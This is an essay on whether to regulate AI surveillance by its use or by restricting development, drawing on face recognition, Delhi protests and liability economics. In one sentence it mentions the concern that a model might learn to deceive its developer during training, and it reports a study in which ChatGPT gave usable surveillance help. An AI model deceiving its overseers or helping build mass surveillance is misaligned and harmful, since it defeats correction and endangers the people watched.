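# Regulating AI surveillance: laws on use or restrictions on research and development

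## What it means to regulate a use and to restrict development

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people to learn who they are, where they go, what they do or whom they know. Police forces, intelligence agencies, employers, shops, advertisers and jealous partners all practise it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made much of it cheaper. Software now picks a face out of a crowd, links records from separate files and searches video that nobody has time to watch.

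Lawmakers can regulate the use of AI surveillance systems or restrict their development. A law on use forbids or sets conditions on what someone does with a system, whoever built it. For example, it might require police to get a judge's warrant before they search a face database. Such a law applies mostly to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force or a shop, and sometimes to the individual officer or employee who operates it. A restriction on development limits research on a system, or its training, manufacture or release, before anyone uses it. It applies to the developer, the person or organisation that builds or trains the system.

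Lawmakers have to decide which stage of a system's life to regulate, and for which surveillance harms. The answer may be different for a camera at a demonstration than for a chatbot that can compile a dossier.

### What AI adds to surveillance

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others on file. To identify a stranger, it compares one face with many stored ones. NIST, the US standards agency, ran competing algorithms for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), mainly on 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reported that its software had searched a 12-million-record file in NIST's test in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reported that its software made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than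 its 2025 entry. Both figures come from companies advertising their results, and visa photographs are easier to match than a half-turned face at a protest march.

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the similarity score that counts as a match. Without one, the software always returns a ranked list of lookalikes for an investigator to sift. Setting a threshold makes it return a name only when the score is high enough, which suits a camera at a gate. Errors remain either way, and their number grows with the size of the crowd. If one passer-by in a thousand triggers a false match, scanning a march of 20,000 people, none of whom are on file, produces about 20 wrong names.

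US immigration agents already carry such a tool on their phones. Democracy Now! reports that the app, Mobile Fortify, checks a face against 200 million images in government databases. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group citing a government privacy analysis of the app, nobody can opt out, and the agency keeps the data for 15 years, including data on US citizens.

A face or a username reveals more once it is linked to other records. For years a pseudonym gave fair protection online, because unmasking one could take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models, the technology behind chatbots, have eroded that protection. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with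 web search a summary of what remained. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who do. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to price, because a skilled investigator would have spotted the same clues.

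Government files are also connected across agencies. A record that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds on a person can feed into border screening by another agency, Customs and Border Protection, as Kimery found in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026).

After riots in October 2026, French police searched stored video with a program called Système V, which can look for a suspect in thousands of hours of footage from a typed description, according to Filankembo (2026), in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs*. People still did a good deal of the work. The Korea Times' *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026) describes an officer with access to 80,000 cameras following four youths from screen to screen, almost to their homes, and the government put more than 200 investigators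 on the case. The cost per person has fallen a long way, though not to zero. This matters because a force that had to choose its targets when it was paying a detective for hours of work can afford to identify a whole crowd at a few dollars a name.

### The stages at which a law can act

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort AI laws by the actor they target, from chip makers to end users, and note that one company can fill several of these roles. For surveillance, it helps to look at each stage of a system, from the first idea to an individual search. Most of the rules in the table below come from *Mapping AI Policy*, but those on research and individual use are illustrations.

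| Stage | What happens | A rule that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Someone works out a method, such as recognising a face from the side | A ban on public funding for such work (illustration) |
| Data collection | Someone gathers the photographs or text from which a system will learn | Illinois's requirement of consent before an organisation collects biometric data (in force) |
| Training | A developer runs the learning process that yields a working model | Licences for training runs above a set amount of computation (proposed) |
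| Release or sale | The system, or the hardware it needs, passes to someone else | US export controls on advanced AI chips (in force) |
| Acquisition of data | A deployer obtains the records that the finished system will search | Californians' right to have data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, delete their records (in force) |
| Deployment | An organisation puts the system into service | City bans on face recognition by government agencies (in force) |
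| Individual use | One person runs one search | A warrant requirement (illustration) |

The data used to train a surveillance model is easy to confuse with the data the model is later used to search. A face recognition model can be trained on photographs of paid volunteers in one country and then used to search driving-licence photographs in another, so rules requiring the volunteers' consent would not protect the drivers.

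### Rules that fall between the two

Clearly, a city ban on police face recognition regulates use and a requirement to get a licence before training an AI model restricts development, but other rules are harder to classify.

A ban on building a database of faces applies before anyone has searched the database, when it may be part of a product still in development. But taking a person's faceprint without consent also affects that person directly, and a privacy law can forbid it for that reason. The Illinois statute regulates the collection of biometric data, and so also affects how companies train face recognition.

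A ban on selling a product also falls between development and use, since it applies after the developer has finished the product and before the customer has started using it. If the ban covers every buyer, it works as a restriction on release. If it covers only sales to police forces, it is close to a law on use, even though it binds the vendor, because it is based on what the buyer is likely to do with the product.

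A penalty for how a company treats its customers can also restrict development. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo company Everalbum to destroy algorithms it had trained on deceptively obtained photographs.

A restriction on development can also be defined by a use. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a Tennessee bill that would make it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support. Campaigners have proposed the same form of rule for surveillance. ARTICLE 19's *India* records a joint call with Amnesty International and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, for a total ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of face recognition "for mass surveillance purposes". That purpose limits every part of the ban, including the part on development, so an inspector visiting a laboratory would have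 to establish what a face-matching program is for, and might not be able to tell from its code.

The difficulty is greater for general-purpose systems. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, separate models built for a specific task from models built without one, such as large language models. A rule for a task-specific model can refer to the task, but a rule for a general-purpose model can refer to little except technical properties such as size or the computation used in training, which are easy to measure and often a poor guide to harm. They conclude that regulation should target uses and effects. Curl and Rozenshtein, who recommend no particular policy, agree that rules become less precise the earlier they apply, but add that a precise rule on use requires someone who can monitor the uses.

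### One protest, stage by stage

In July 2026, Delhi's police went some way towards identifying everyone at a protest. They placed face recognition units at the entry and exit points of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in the city, and connected them to the police database, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026). An AI-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), says the police identified more than 2,500 people, all with criminal records. The other protesters were presumably not in the database.

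A legislature could restrict research by forbidding work on recognising faces in crowds, or by refusing to pay for it. A ban would bind universities and company laboratories within the legislature's territory, but not laboratories abroad, and it could not withdraw methods that researchers have already published.

A law requiring consent for data collection would bind whoever gathers the training photographs. It could slow the developer down or raise the price of the system. It would stop the police from using facial recognition only if no developer could lawfully gather enough photographs of faces.

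A licence requirement or ban on training would bind the developer of a face-matching model. A police force with its own programmers might then ask a general-purpose chatbot to help build a system. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable guidance on 33 of 55 direct requests for surveillance help. One request, which does not look obviously malicious, was for a system to run face recognition on 500 camera feeds at once. A rule meant to prevent such answers would have to bind the chatbot's developer too.

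**Release or sale.** A sales ban would bind the vendor, and an export licence would bind a foreign vendor if its own government imposed one. A procurement rule would bind the police as buyers. McConvey reported in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (2026) that Delhi's force is planning to acquire riot vans with AI equipment and a network of face recognition cameras. A rule at this stage could still affect those purchases, but not equipment the force already owns.

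**Acquisition of data.** The photographs the police hold determine whether they can identify some of a crowd or all of it. To identify people without criminal records, they need named photographs of the general public from driving licences, passports or social media. A law could bar the licensing office from handing over its files, a company from copying pictures from social media, or the police from buying them. Limits on how long the police keep footage also restrict the data available to them. The News Minute's *Explained*, citing the Internet Freedom Foundation, counts about 25,000 cameras in Delhi's network, and the police cannot identify anyone from footage they have deleted.

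**Deployment.** A rule against face recognition at public assemblies would bind the police force as an organisation. An Indian member of parliament, A. A. Rahim, has asked the Supreme Court to intervene at this stage, as Bakshi reported in *MP Moves Supreme Court Against Police Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). SFLC.in, an Indian campaign group, lists number-plate readers, body cameras and smart glasses among the tools that police reportedly took to the protests. A ban that mentions only faces would still let police read the number plates of cars parked nearby.

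A law could regulate individual uses by requiring officers to have a warrant, or suspicion of a particular offence, before they run a search. After clashes at one march, Delhi's police said they would check footage against criminal databases to find people involved in violence. A warrant rule could allow a search for a man who struck a constable but forbid one for the several thousand people marching behind him. A technology-neutral law, which forbids an act whatever the tool, could also work here. For example, a ban on police compiling a register of peaceful protesters would apply whether they used software or a notebook.

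Delhi's face recognition system shows why it can be hard to choose between restricting development and regulating use. In January 2018, the city's high court directed the police to use face recognition for one purpose, finding missing children, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020). In December 2019, the police used the same software to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, as NDTV reported. A ban on development in 2018 would have blocked the search for missing children, while a law on use could have prevented the screening only if it had been in place before the rally.

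### Four tests for any rule

Rules at such different stages need a common measure, and four tests supply one.

A rule that restricts identifying people may not prevent the harm, because identification is often only the first step. One lawsuit alleges that the US Department of Homeland Security used technology to identify people who were observing immigration agents and then revoked privileges such as faster airport screening, as Fischler reported in *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (2026). In a Maine case, Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that agents routinely photographed observers' faces and number plates, and that a record on one woman led border officers to detain her and her spouse. The government had earlier told the court that the agents were acting on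 their own. If the allegations are true, a ban on face recognition would have dealt with only part of the problem. A rule against opening a file on someone for lawful observation would have addressed the detention more directly.

Curl and Rozenshtein note that an inspector can check fairly easily whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, but much less easily whether a company's internal practice matches its promises. They also cite criminology research showing that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The largest training runs use thousands of chips in data centres that consume a lot of electricity, and some of these centres are visible from satellites. A face-matching model needs far less computing power. A police officer's search with one may leave no record outside the force's own logs, and the person whose face was searched has no way of knowing it happened.

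Restrictions on research and laws on use can both hinder legitimate work, because much surveillance technology is dual-use (it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes). The search for missing children in Delhi is one legitimate use, and research on surveillance methods is another. Lermen and colleagues had to build an unmasking agent to measure the danger, and they withheld the agent and its exact instructions to limit misuse. A broad ban on research would prohibit their experiment unless it contained a research exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act. A law that completely bans use at public assemblies would also prevent a search for a violent attacker there.

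**Does the rule bind the state?** In the protest example the police deploy the system, and a privacy law written for companies may not apply to them. Carnegie Endowment found that India's home ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note as the legal basis for its face recognition programme. The note is a procedural document, and in Carnegie's view it gave no valid legal basis. A restriction on development can bind a government indirectly by depriving it of a supplier, unless the government builds the system itself or exempts its own contractors. Enforcement is also a problem if only a public authority can bring a case, because the state then has to act against itself. A private right of action lets a person scanned by the police go to court without waiting for the authority to act.

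## The proposal to regulate use and leave development alone

In January 2025, as American state legislatures opened their new sessions, the venture capital firm a16z published a short case for laws on use. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argued that governments have long regulated technology by what people do with it and should treat AI the same way. John deVadoss made a similar case in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026. The argument has four premises:

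1. People come to harm when someone uses a system, not while someone is building it.
2. The law already forbids most harmful acts whatever the tool, so a fraudster who uses AI is still guilty of fraud.
3. Rules on development burden small firms and legitimate users. A large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers to work on compliance, and a startup can't.
4. Models and methods spread once someone releases them, so control at the source leaks.

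If all four hold, lawmakers should enforce the laws they have, write new laws on use where they find a gap, and leave development alone.

Perault accepts that enforcement may cost money. Prosecutors may need technical training to build cases against people who misuse AI, and agencies may need to share what they know. He would also allow new laws if they address a risk for which there is evidence and their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including harm to competition. The proposal therefore has a narrow version, which only enforces existing law, and a wider one, which adds new laws on use. The difference is large for surveillance because much of it is legal.

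The premise that harm comes from use rather than development is mostly right for surveillance. A face-matching program on a laboratory computer does not identify people in the street. The exception is collecting faceprints without consent.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, made a more sweeping version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He dismissed four common fears about AI, including mass unemployment, but accepted a fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He answered that breaking into the Pentagon's computers and stealing from a bank are already crimes. He said he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was still legal, and that if a new one appeared, "we ban that use". He also wanted governments to use AI for defence, including to hunt terrorists, which is a form of surveillance.

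Andreessen wrote that AI is mathematics and code, and that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, papers and open-source software. To stop that, he argued, a government would have to monitor every computer. This is a good objection to a ban on all AI, because enforcing it would require more surveillance than it prevented. It is a weaker objection to licensing only the largest training runs, because inspectors would only need to watch a small number of very large data centres.

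A year later, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) applied the argument to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote that a model is general-purpose software, like a web browser or a word processor, and that its creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. If the law made creators liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. He asked instead for rules on high-risk applications, including criminal justice, which would cover a good deal of police surveillance.

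By June, Howard (2024) had refined the point in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, recommending that legislation cover systems, meaning the products that people build around a model, rather than the models. He then learned from a California legislative committee that the bill's original definitions had been aimed at systems. After the governor vetoed the bill that September, an opponent celebrated in a letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, and repeated that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate technology rather than applications.

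The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) gave the argument its best technical support in *AI safety is not a model property*. They pointed out that a model usually lacks the facts that separate a harmful request from an innocent one. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may read like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the model has no access to the malicious web page behind the link. A developer who wanted to be certain that a model never helped with phishing would therefore have to stop it writing emails. Face matching software also lacks the facts it would need. It receives two photographs, and nothing in them shows whether the operator is looking for a lost child or for a woman who has left a violent husband.

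Narayanan and Kapoor still give developers some responsibility. They make an exception for content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also think that developers, who profit from beneficial uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful ones, but see no legal tool that could enforce this. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), is closer to their position than the two papers' titles suggest. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

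Andreessen and Perault have a financial interest in the outcome. Their firm invests in AI companies, and Andreessen's essay ends with a promise to back as many AI builders as it can. A rule that made models more expensive to build could lower the value of those investments. The essay divides supporters of AI regulation into sincere reformers and people who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen never examines his own motives. The premises could still be true, but the claim about burdens on startups needs evidence from someone else, because Perault's article gives no figures for it.

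### Hammers, cars and medicines

Perault compares AI to hammers and internet protocols. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers do not write a separate code for making hammers. US lawmakers also did not impose duties on the development of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over a network, or of the protocols behind websites and email. They held users and applications accountable for breaking the law.

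Both comparisons are fair but incomplete, because governments also regulate the design of cars, aircraft and medicines. Carmakers have to build vehicles that withstand a crash at a set speed, and drug companies have to test medicines before selling them. Bengio (2024), a prominent AI researcher who supported SB 1047, added electrical appliances and buildings to the list and called such rules common sense for any sector that makes potentially dangerous products.

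Design rules make most sense when a product can injure people who use it as intended and buyers can't judge the danger themselves. They suit pills better than hammers, because a patient can't tell by looking whether a pill is toxic. Face recognition is partly like a pill. It sometimes misidentifies people in ordinary use, and someone the police arrest by mistake has no chance to inspect the software beforehand, so a minimum standard of accuracy would help protect them.

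An accuracy standard would not protect a protester whom the software identifies correctly, and greater accuracy makes that harm worse. Unlike safety standards for cars, which make cars safer, accuracy standards make a face recognition system more useful to whoever controls it. The comparison with cars therefore supports rules against malfunction, but most of the harm from surveillance comes from systems that work.

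For those systems, lawmakers can either restrict who may search for whom or ban the product altogether. The United States took the second course with devices designed mainly for secret wiretapping, which federal law forbids companies to make or sell. That ban makes sense because such devices have hardly any innocent use. A general-purpose language model has many, and a face-matching program falls somewhere between the two. Jacobs's notes offer a better guide than the comparison with a hammer or a car. He argues that no technology is neutral, because each one makes some acts easier than others, and so lawmakers have to look at technologies case by case.

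### Liability after harm and regulation before it

For decades, economists have studied the choice between punishing harm and preventing it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes a wrongdoer pay after doing harm, with regulation, which sets a safety standard in advance. It identifies four conditions that determine which works better. The table applies them to two examples of secret surveillance.

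| Condition | Liability works better when | A shop secretly scans its customers | Police secretly scan a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Those who run the activity understand it better than a regulator does | The shop knows what it is looking for | The police know, and may have reasons to keep it secret |
| Ability to pay | The wrongdoer can pay for all the harm | A large chain probably can, a small firm may not | The state can, with taxpayers' money |
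| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know of the harm and who did it | Low, because customers don't know | Low, for the same reason |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts have little to do | High for many small claims | High if the evidence is secret |

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem into a formula. A company spends an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the company spends more, and an accident would do harm h. Society is best off if the company minimises

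x + p(x) × h,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. But victims sue only with probability q, and the company can't pay more than its assets, y. A company that looks after its own interests therefore minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. If some victims never sue, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the company spends too little on precautions.

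Suppose a company runs a face-search service, and spending $30,000 a year on checks would cut the chance of an employee using it to stalk someone from 10% to 2%. If the harm would be $1 million, the checks prevent $80,000 of expected harm and are well worth the money. But if victims sue only one time in four, the checks save the company just $20,000 in expected damages, so it doesn't pay for them. The same is true if every victim sues but the company has only $300,000 in assets, because the checks then save it $24,000.

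Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator in Shavell's model does not know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for companies that pose little risk and too lax for those that pose a lot. This is a more exact form of Perault's complaint about burdens. Shavell found that a combination often works best: a moderate standard for everyone, with the threat of lawsuits pushing the more dangerous companies to do more. But liability adds nothing to regulation if the chance of a suit is low enough, and secret surveillance is close to that case.

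Liability costs less to enforce than inspection. Shavell (2012) showed that courts applying a negligence rule examine someone's conduct only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to check people who have harmed nobody. But this advantage depends on someone noticing the harm, and a customer who doesn't know that a shop has scanned her face won't complain.

Lawsuits can also burden business more than regulation does. When courts make mistakes, companies cannot predict what they will have to pay, and some stay out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that safety standards set in advance can then encourage companies to enter and innovate, if those that comply face smaller penalties or none. A startup might well prefer a clear rule on collecting photographs to waiting several years for a jury's verdict. Perault's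 article does not discuss this possibility.

Shavell's theory concerns whether a rule acts before or after harm occurs, not whether it applies to use or to development. A warrant requirement, for example, is a law on use that acts before any harm. So when lawsuits fail to deter secret surveillance, lawmakers don't have to restrict research. They can start with rules on use that apply in advance. The case for restricting sale or development is strongest where outsiders can't observe the use at all.

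### What it takes to deter secret surveillance

A fine deters someone seeking profit only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Suppose the law sets a $1 million fine for secretly matching customers' faces against a commercial database, and a chain of shops would make $300,000 a year by doing so. If the authorities have a 5% chance of finding out each year, the expected fine is $50,000, which leaves the chain with an expected gain of $250,000 a year from breaking the law.

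The legislature could raise the fine, but at a 5% chance of detection it would have to exceed $6 million to deter the chain. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the equivalent rule for damages. If a wrongdoer pays only with probability q, damages should equal the harm divided by q. A victim who suffers $10,000 of harm and has a one-in-twenty chance of winning anything should receive $200,000 if she wins. Courts may hesitate to award twenty times the loss, and a company can't pay more than its assets. If the chain has $4 million in assets, no fine will deter it at a 5% chance of detection, because its expected loss is at most $200,000 a year.

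The authorities could instead improve their chance of detecting violations. With the fine at $1 million, that chance has to rise above 30%. Raising it is hard, but also helps against offenders who can't pay large fines.

Private lawsuits also work poorly when the harm is spread thinly. If the chain scans 20,000 customers and each suffers $50 of harm, the total harm is $1 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $50. Even successful claims are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Collective lawsuits and fixed damages for each violation make small claims worth bringing, but somebody must first discover the scanning.

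Lawmakers can make misuse more likely to be discovered by requiring shops to put up notices, police forces to log every search, and both to admit outside auditors. These are all laws on use. But a log is of little value if an officer can delete the record of an improper search. To prevent that, lawmakers might have to require vendors to sell only software that keeps a permanent record, which is a rule on design. Narayanan and Kapoor's standards for companies that host models would work in a similar way. Both measures would also reduce privacy, because someone has to review police searches, and a company that monitors its customers' requests for misuse also reads many innocent ones.

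A serious law on the use of AI surveillance may need some help from the people who build the systems. Such a law would not leave development entirely alone, but it would restrict it far less than a ban on research.

### Lawful surveillance, official users and permanent harm

The premise that existing law covers the harm is the weakest of the four. Much of the surveillance that worries people is legal. In the United States a person may generally photograph strangers in the street, and companies sell records of where people's phones have been. Enforcing the laws against theft, fraud and hacking more vigorously would not stop any of this. Andreessen's statement that he knew of no bad use that was still legal is hard to accept, unless he doesn't consider such surveillance bad.

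Defenders can reply that legislatures should then pass new laws on use. American health privacy law offers a precedent. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* notes that HIPAA, which protects patients' records, predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare and still shapes how AI tools handle patient data. Laws on use can also reach systems that a restriction on advanced AI would miss. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a survey of about 50 kinds of software that predict how individuals will behave, including tools that predict crime. Most of them rely on statistical techniques that are decades old.

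I find no flaw in this reply as far as the logic goes.

But the reply changes the proposal by replacing Andreessen's "We don't even need new laws" with a large programme of privacy legislation, which anyone who relies on the reply ought to support. The new laws will have gaps too. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out, in discussing government AI systems, that nobody can write rules for every situation and that exploiting a loophole is legal by definition.

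A second objection is that the state often conducts the surveillance itself. Perault writes about criminals, companies and consumers, and he relies on prosecutors and public agencies to enforce the law. When a police force breaks a surveillance law, a fine only moves money from one public account to another, so the calculation about the chain of shops hardly applies.

The law has other ways to control officials. A court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search or order a police force to delete its files. A legislature can refuse to pay for a system or insist on approving it first. But none of these controls follows from the comparison with hammers, which depends on a government willing to prosecute. Restrictions on development may not bind officials, since a government can exempt itself. Andreessen does worry about state surveillance in China, and describes the Chinese government's vision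 of AI as "authoritarian population control". His remedy is for the United States to win the race in AI, which would not settle what an American police force may do with the technology.

Some harm also lasts after damages are paid. People can't change their faces as they would a password, and a violent former partner who has learned where someone lives will still know it. Defenders of laws on use can answer that a ban on certain searches, or a warrant requirement, applies before the harm occurs and doesn't restrict research. This is a good answer as long as people obey the rule or outsiders can detect violations.

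The case for regulating only use is less convincing when a model is released, because nobody can reverse the release once other people have copies. This could be a reason to decide on controls before release, though supporters of laws on use treat it equally as a reason not to control models at the source. The right conclusion depends on how many developers can build such a model. Restraint in one country achieves little if hundreds of laboratories can train a good face-matching model, but if only a few companies can build a system, a rule that binds them at least gains time. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added substantial risk for one invasion of privacy, fake intimate images of people who had not consented.

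### Regulating the largest developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a third option for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They would regulate the large companies that develop these models, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. Their example is a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law might require only that the company disclose its safety tests and any dangerous abilities it discovers. At the other extreme, inspectors might supervise the company as closely as a nuclear power station.

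Ball and Ramakrishnan model their proposal on bank regulation. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, because a company can change its models at any time and some dangers, such as the theft of its technical secrets, have little to do with any one model. A high spending threshold would also exempt startups, which would address much of Perault's complaint while still regulating larger developers.

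They dispute his view that laws on use are less burdensome. Far more organisations use AI than build it, and a law on use can apply to all of them. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball had earlier quoted and agreed with another writer's version of this point in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. The Texas bill was unusually broad, however. A law that forbids police to run face searches without a warrant affects only the police, and only when they run those searches.

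General-purpose models also have too many uses for lawmakers to list. According to openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses people will find for a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating it use by use is a "losing game of whac-a-mole". Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers arise during training, for example if a model learns to deceive its developer, and that users could hardly detect them. These are good reasons to have some rules for frontier developers, but they apply less to surveillance, where the harmful uses are fairly well known and the user usually does the harm.

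Ball and Ramakrishnan do not consider how to regulate narrow systems that perform specific tasks, such as facial recognition. Their suggested law would not cover a company that specializes in face recognition, because such a company is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year and is not trying to build a model that can do a wide range of intellectual work. The law would cover the developer of a leading chatbot that helps someone connect 500 cameras to a face-matching program, and could make the developer disclose what it knows about such requests. Regulating the face-matching program and the person running it would still require a separate law.

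## Clearview AI under privacy, theft and hacking law

Clearview AI, an American company, sells government agencies a search engine for faces. It built its database by copying photographs from the web without asking the people in them. Few outsiders had heard of the company until The New York Times investigated it in January 2020. Since then, opponents in several countries have challenged it under most of the laws that might apply. The results help show whether existing law already covers the harm.

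### How the face search works

Clearview scrapes public web pages, using programs called crawlers to visit them and copy what they find. Its sources include news sites, employment sites, social networks and the payment app Venmo, according to Moritz College of Law (2023). The company keeps each photograph of a face with a link to the page it came from.

As in other face recognition software, a model then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train such models so that two photographs of the same person produce similar vectors. A common measure of the similarity between vectors a and b is

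cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Real vectors usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. If a new photograph gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a stored one gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), their similarity is 0.98. A stored face with the vector (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores only 0.28.

When an officer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the system returns the matching pictures with their links. Hamilton (2026) noted in the federal appeals court ruling *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that such a search can reveal someone's name, personal relationships, and political and religious affiliations.

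Clearview advertises a database of more than 60 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Wrong matches increase with the size of the database as well as the size of the crowd. If one stored image in a billion wrongly passed the match threshold, a single search would return about 60 pictures of other people.

Hacking, theft, copyright and contract law mostly concern Clearview's copying of photographs, while biometric privacy law concerns the vector it computes from each face.

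### Hacking law and public web pages

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Someone who suffers a loss from the intrusion can also sue, but usually only if the loss reaches $5,000 in a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in June 2021, in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. Van Buren had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database for a man who said he wanted to know whether a woman was an undercover officer. The request was an FBI sting. Prosecutors argued that Van Buren exceeded his authorised access because his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files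 or databases that are off limits to him, and that Van Buren was entitled to use this database, whatever his motive.

The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. It did not decide whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

In hiQ v. LinkedIn, a federal appeals court in California found that the hacking law's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to web pages that anyone can open without a password. hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave, which is itself a form of surveillance. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in April 2022, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider in light of Van Buren. The ruling was preliminary, and it binds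 only courts in the western states.

Clearview's position is similar to hiQ's. According to Hamilton, the plaintiffs in the main class action against Clearview alleged only that it had scraped and analysed publicly available photographs, not that it had hacked anything or tricked anyone. Its position might be different if it had collected pictures from private accounts. In 2016, the same California court held that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to enter password-protected Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop.

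Even if scraping did count as hacking, most people in the database would gain little. Only those who suffer damage or loss as the Act defines them can sue, and in Van Buren the Court read those terms as focused on technical harm, such as corrupted files. A website might be able to show harm of that kind, but a woman could not sue on the ground that her holiday photographs helped a stranger find her.

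Courts could have read the Act more broadly, but search engines, web archives, journalists and researchers studying discrimination by websites also rely on scraping. If scraping were a crime whenever a site objected, large platforms could decide who may study them. The court in hiQ worried about "information monopolies" for this reason.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects Clearview from hackers. In February 2020, the company told customers that an intruder had obtained its client list, which is the kind of break-in Congress meant the Act to cover. Van Buren v. United States limits prosecutors' use of the Act against Clearview's users. An officer with a valid account who looks up a former girlfriend probably doesn't violate the Act, though he may break his department's rules or a state law.

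### Theft, copyright and contract

Theft normally means taking someone's property with the intention of keeping it from them. When Clearview copies a photograph, the owner still has it. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in Dowling v. United States (1985), when it held that a man who shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records had infringed copyright but had not transported stolen goods. An English court had similarly held in 1979 that a student who read an exam paper in advance and gave it back had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property.

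Copyright law forbids some copying, but it protects the photographer, so someone who appears in a friend's picture usually has no claim. A photographer in the United States has to register the work before suing, and hardly anyone registers snapshots. Fixed damages, which start at $750 per work, are generally available only if the photographer registered before the infringement. Clearview could also argue fair use, since American courts have allowed search engines to copy images to help people find them. Copyright also protects only the expression in a picture, so it gives nobody control over the measurements of a face.

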